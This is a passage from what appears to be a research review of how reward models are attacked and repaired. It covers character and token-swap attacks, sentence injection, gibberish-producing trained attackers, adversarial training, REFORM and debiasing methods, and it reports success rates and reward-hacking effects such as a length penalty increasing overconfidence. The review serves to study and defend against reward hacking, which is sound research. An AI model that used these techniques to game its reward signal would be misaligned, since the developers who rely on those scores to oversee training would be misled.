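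However, Bukharin and colleagues' attacker started from a fluent model, used no mapping, and still learned to put gibberish in the middle of long answers. Its reward was designed to find disagreement, so this doesn't show that a policy trained only on the proxy reward would do the same. But partly nonsensical text can also exploit this kind of weakness, and a mostly fluent answer is far easier to reach than complete nonsense. The most informative test would be to train TOMPA's attacker on the same targets without the mapping, once with a KL penalty and once without.

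A developer who uses a reward model to filter a large collection of text, or to rank answers that outsiders submit, can't rely on a KL penalty because the text doesn't come from a policy the developer controls. Random tokens scored so badly that accidental garbage is unlikely to get through, but someone who can query the reward model often enough could produce garbage that does. TOMPA's training used about 800,000 scores, after which a single attacker worked on almost every new prompt.

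## Whether repairs against one search hold against another, 2025 to 2026

Developers can use the exploits a search finds to repair the reward model. The usual method is adversarial training, in which they add each exploit to the preference data as a rejected answer and retrain the model. Bukharin and colleagues did this with their attacker's responses.

A reward model retrained on texts found by one search may have learned a general rule about quality or only to give that kind of text lower scores. If it has learned only to penalize missing punctuation, for example, it may still overrate gibberish with commas in it. The developer has to attack it with a different search to find out. Bukharin and colleagues retested their models with new attackers of the same kind but, as Tamber and colleagues point out, didn't try standard attacks such as token swaps.

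### Which training protects against which attack

Tamber and colleagues tested this kind of transfer directly, using four attacks:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens using HotFlip's estimate.
- Masked-model swaps take their replacements from ModernBERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and produce more readable text.
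- Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence.

The first three attacks edit a rejected response and succeed if it then scores above the chosen one. Sentence injection edits the chosen response, and any rise in its score counts as a success.

To train against simple edits, gradient-guided swaps or injection, the researchers make a single edit to each response in a training batch and add a penalty to the usual loss:

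penalty = w · max(0, s(edited) − s(original))².

If the original scores 2 and the edited version 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the edited version scores lower, the penalty is zero. Two other methods don't imitate an attack. One shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the loss and trains on the result. The other trains the model to give a response and its paraphrase the same score. A combined method uses everything except the paraphrases.

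The target was a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers attacked 300 rejected responses to 100 prompts, all of which the models had ranked correctly beforehand. With training of medium strength, the attack success rates were:

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
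| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on gradient-guided swaps also protected against simple edits. With a heavier penalty, it cut the success rate of simple edits to 30.3%, almost the same as the 29.7% from heavier training on simple edits. The model had therefore learned something that applied beyond the edits in its training data, possibly that damaging a text shouldn't raise its score.

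That lesson would help less against text that stays readable. Even after the heavier training on gradient-guided swaps, masked-model swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time. The training did raise the attack's average from 49 steps to 140, counting each failure as the maximum of 512. But the attack needs only scores and a freely available language model, so a repair that mainly slows it down offers limited protection.

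Some of these successes may reflect real improvements to the text. In one printed example, the user asks for a guide to building a racial slur generator, and the rejected response complies. After 195 masked-model swaps, the response ends by warning that generating racist content is illegal. The first five steps of the guide remain, so the response shouldn't outscore a refusal, but part of its higher score is justified.

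Only training that included sentence injection gave much protection against it. The reward model was already hard to fool this way before training, which left little room for improvement. Rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, were more vulnerable. Training them on injected sentences cut the attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.20%, while after training on simple edits the rate was 23.0%.

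More preference data sometimes protects a reward model about as well as adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was built from the same language model and trained on 26 million preference pairs. Simple-edit attacks succeeded against it 57.3% of the time and attacks with gradient-guided swaps 68.3% of the time, close to the rates for combined training. But both attacks succeeded at least 84% of the time against the versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters, so more data doesn't reliably make a reward model robust.

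### How a small budget can exaggerate a repair

Tamber and colleagues show how strongly the search budget affects whether a repair appears to work. Their example is a retriever, a network that scores passages for relevance to a search query. They made simple edits to irrelevant passages and counted a success when an edited passage ranked first among 8.8 million.

| Training | 128 steps, 8 beams | 512 steps, 16 beams |
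|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Heavy training on simple edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The smaller search requests at most 8,192 scores for each passage, a sixteenth of the larger search's budget. The repair prevents 87% of successful attacks by the smaller search but only 22% by the larger one, so most of the apparent protection came from making the search slower.

The researchers didn't repeat this comparison on reward models, but their other results suggest the same thing could happen there. After heavy training on gradient-guided swaps, 42.0% of attacks using these swaps still succeeded. Attacks took 382 steps on average, with failures counted as 512, so the successful ones must have averaged about 200. A search that stopped at 128 steps would probably have missed many of them.

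### Policy training on the repaired models

Tamber and colleagues tested whether protection against these attacks matters in ordinary training, since the attacks' edits produce text that a policy would rarely write. They trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and repaired reward models of the same size, and used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With a KL penalty of 0.02, the policy trained on the medium-strength repaired model won 46.1% of the comparisons, and the policy trained on the ordinary model won 39.9%. The policies trained on repaired models also stayed closer to their starting model.

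The repaired model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons, which might explain the difference. But a more heavily repaired model matched the ordinary model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, and its policies did about as well as the first repaired model's. That makes it more likely that robustness itself helped.

The gain is modest, and the experiment wasn't a severe test, because training against the ordinary reward model also improved the policy. That policy's answers beat the starting model's 52.5% of the time and lost 40.3%. Since training hadn't collapsed, the results don't show whether the repair would prevent a collapse in a longer run.

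### Using the reward model to write its own hard cases

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a search that writes fluent responses from scratch. Their method, REFORM, looks for both bad answers that the reward model overrates and good answers that it underrates.

To find overrated answers, they need a model that writes bad ones, so they train a policy on preference data with the chosen and rejected labels reversed. At each position, the policy proposes its five most probable tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each one added. The search takes the token with the highest value of

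s(x, text so far + token) + α · log p(token),

where p is the token's probability under the policy and α controls how much fluency matters. Suppose one token leads to a score of 1.2 and has probability 0.5, while another leads to 1.5 and has probability 0.05. With α = 0.1, the totals are 1.13 and 1.20, so the search takes the second token. With α = 0.2, they are 1.06 and 0.90, so it takes the first.

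A response of 300 tokens requires 1,500 scores, far fewer than the large token searches use, and the search doesn't need the reward model's weights. The search's weakness is that the reward model was trained to score complete responses, so its score for half a response only roughly predicts the final score. To find underrated answers, the search uses a policy trained on the original labels and looks for low scores.

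Pathmanathan and Huang compared this guided search with random changes and with attribute-based rewrites, in which a large language model changes a named attribute of an answer. The guided search was better at finding good answers that the reward model underrated, but only about as effective as the other two methods at finding overrated bad answers. It found more overrated answers when it considered ten or more tokens at each position, but the text became less readable. Its main advantage for finding exploits is therefore that it needs neither a list of attributes nor calls to a large model.

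### What retraining on the hard cases gained

To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang take the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found especially influential. They generate a new version of each answer, keep the versions that reverse the reward model's ranking, add them to the original data and retrain from scratch. On 512 ordinary test pairs from a safety dataset, accuracy fell from 68.75% to 67.01%, or nine pairs. On a second dataset, it fell from 63.28% to 62.69%, or three pairs.

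Training the existing model further on only the new pairs was far worse, with an accuracy of 51.51%, barely above chance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal state raised accuracy only to 52.32%. A developer who fixes exploits by briefly training on them without the original data could therefore ruin the reward model.

The repaired models were more robust on average to four fixed edits, though slightly worse on capitalization: making an answer wordier, and capitalizing, repeating or misspelling its harmful words. The test changes only the preferred answers, so it measures whether good answers keep their rank, not whether bad answers can gain a high score. The guided search had also already produced answers with odd capitals, misspellings and padding, so the four edits resembled some of the training examples. Running the guided search again on the repaired model would be a harder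 test.

The automatic labels could also introduce new errors. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The human-preferred answer suggests glitter and scores 3.23. The search produced a long, garbled refusal that scores −3.56, and the method treats this refusal as a good answer that the model underrates. The low score seems reasonable, since the refusal is unhelpful and hard to read. If it entered the training data as a preferred answer, the repair would train the reward model to overrate garbled text.

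Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model can overrate such text without harming training, because the starting policy doesn't generate it. This is plausible for best-of-n and for training with a strong KL penalty, but not when the reward model scores text that outsiders submit.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

A developer can also repair a reward model by finding a feature it overrates and removing that feature's effect on the score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that policy training can then exploit something else. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on scores from Skywork-V2-8B and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the response, with four runs for each penalty.

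Under the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether the policy was right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of questions that require a written answer, fell from 56% to 41%, while multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

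As a simplified example, suppose the reward adds 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 points per unit of confidence. Under the starting model, both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedges. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy's average confidence changes by 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, because the reward for length lowers confidence as much as the reward for confidence raises it. Removing the reward for length leaves a change of 0.5, so the policy becomes more confident even though the reward for confidence is unchanged.

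If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting model, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the repair. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that, with the reward model, the repair and the test data all fixed, different starting models can lead to a clean success, a success that comes with a new bias, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. No score calculated only on the fixed test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every response. Comparing the optimized policies from before and after the repair can, provided that researchers measure quality and the other features that might change.

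The reason the bias moved is less certain in the experiment than in the theorem. A length penalty may make answers less accurate simply by leaving less room for relevant information. The penalty also used fixed values, not an estimate of how much the reward model overrated length. Several newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues already penalized length, and if this one did too, any further penalty was an overcorrection. Training a policy on the length penalty alone would show how much of the damage occurs without the reward model's scores.

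A correlation between two features doesn't reliably predict how correcting a bias toward one will affect the bias toward the other. In 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the writer's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment, although this difference in length suggested that a length penalty might encourage it.

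### Debiasing methods that report lasting gains

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published debiasing methods on five reward models, using best-of-n. One method fits a curve of score against length, then subtracts it from the score. On a set of general requests, this lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

That correlation pools responses to different prompts, but best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now preferred shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Win rates on general requests fell below the original level for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one. The other method, which removes a direction associated with a bias from the model's internal state, still improved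 results for four of the five.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, report more consistent gains from a method that edits only the final layer, the weights that turn the reward model's internal state into a score. For each of several named features, they estimate a direction C in the internal state that varies with the feature. They then change the weights w to

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C,

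where λ controls the strength of the edit. Suppose w = (1, 2) and C = (0, 1), and two responses have internal states (3, 1) and (2, 3). They originally score 5 and 8. With λ = 1, the weights become (1, 0) and the scores become 3 and 2, so the ranking reverses. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 4 and 5, and the original ranking remains.

The method limits each edit so that accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs doesn't fall too far. For a new dataset, it selects which edits to apply without using human preference labels. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark designed to expose such biases, from 52.5% to 60.8%. The gain was 18.0 points on a benchmark of pairs in which style conflicts with the human preference. Such pairs favour a model whose scores don't depend on style, so this gain doesn't measure the average benefit on ordinary requests.

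Liu, Miao and colleagues also used the same edited reward model for best-of-n selection and policy training. Unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy both fell, while a language-model judge rated overall quality about the same. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score because they come from responses that the edited model selected or trained a policy to write. They also show that reducing verbosity needn't increase sycophancy.

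These gains are compatible with the results of Lamparth and colleagues, who found no significant change in sycophancy either. The damage in their experiment appeared in confidence and factual accuracy, which the main downstream evaluation of the edited model doesn't measure separately. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published debiasing studies. Of these, 12 reported better policies and no declines, but none measured enough other features to rule out a new bias.

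### Which combinations researchers have tested

The main experiments in these four studies cover the following combinations of repair and search:

| Repair | Token search | Best-of-n | Policy training | Trained attacker | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined adversarial training (Tamber and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
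| Length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published debiasing methods, retested (Lamparth and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edits to the final layer (Liu, Miao and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns contain no tests. Earlier work on trained attackers includes one partial cross-test. Beigi and colleagues found that a reward model retrained on Adv-RM's attacks produced less sycophancy than an ordinary one. But that experiment used ordinary policy training, and it doesn't show whether a model repaired against token swaps would resist a trained attacker.

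The penalty that Tamber and colleagues use may not hold against TOMPA, because it compares each response with a version one edit away and so doesn't directly constrain scores for text as far from any real answer as TOMPA's gibberish. Adding that gibberish to the training data as rejected answers might fix this, or it might only teach the reward model to reject the tokens TOMPA uses most. A reward model could also learn to penalize damaged text while still overrating fluent habits such as invented quotations, which evolutionary search can find. Tamber and colleagues have released their code and models, so other researchers could run both searches without first repeating the repair.
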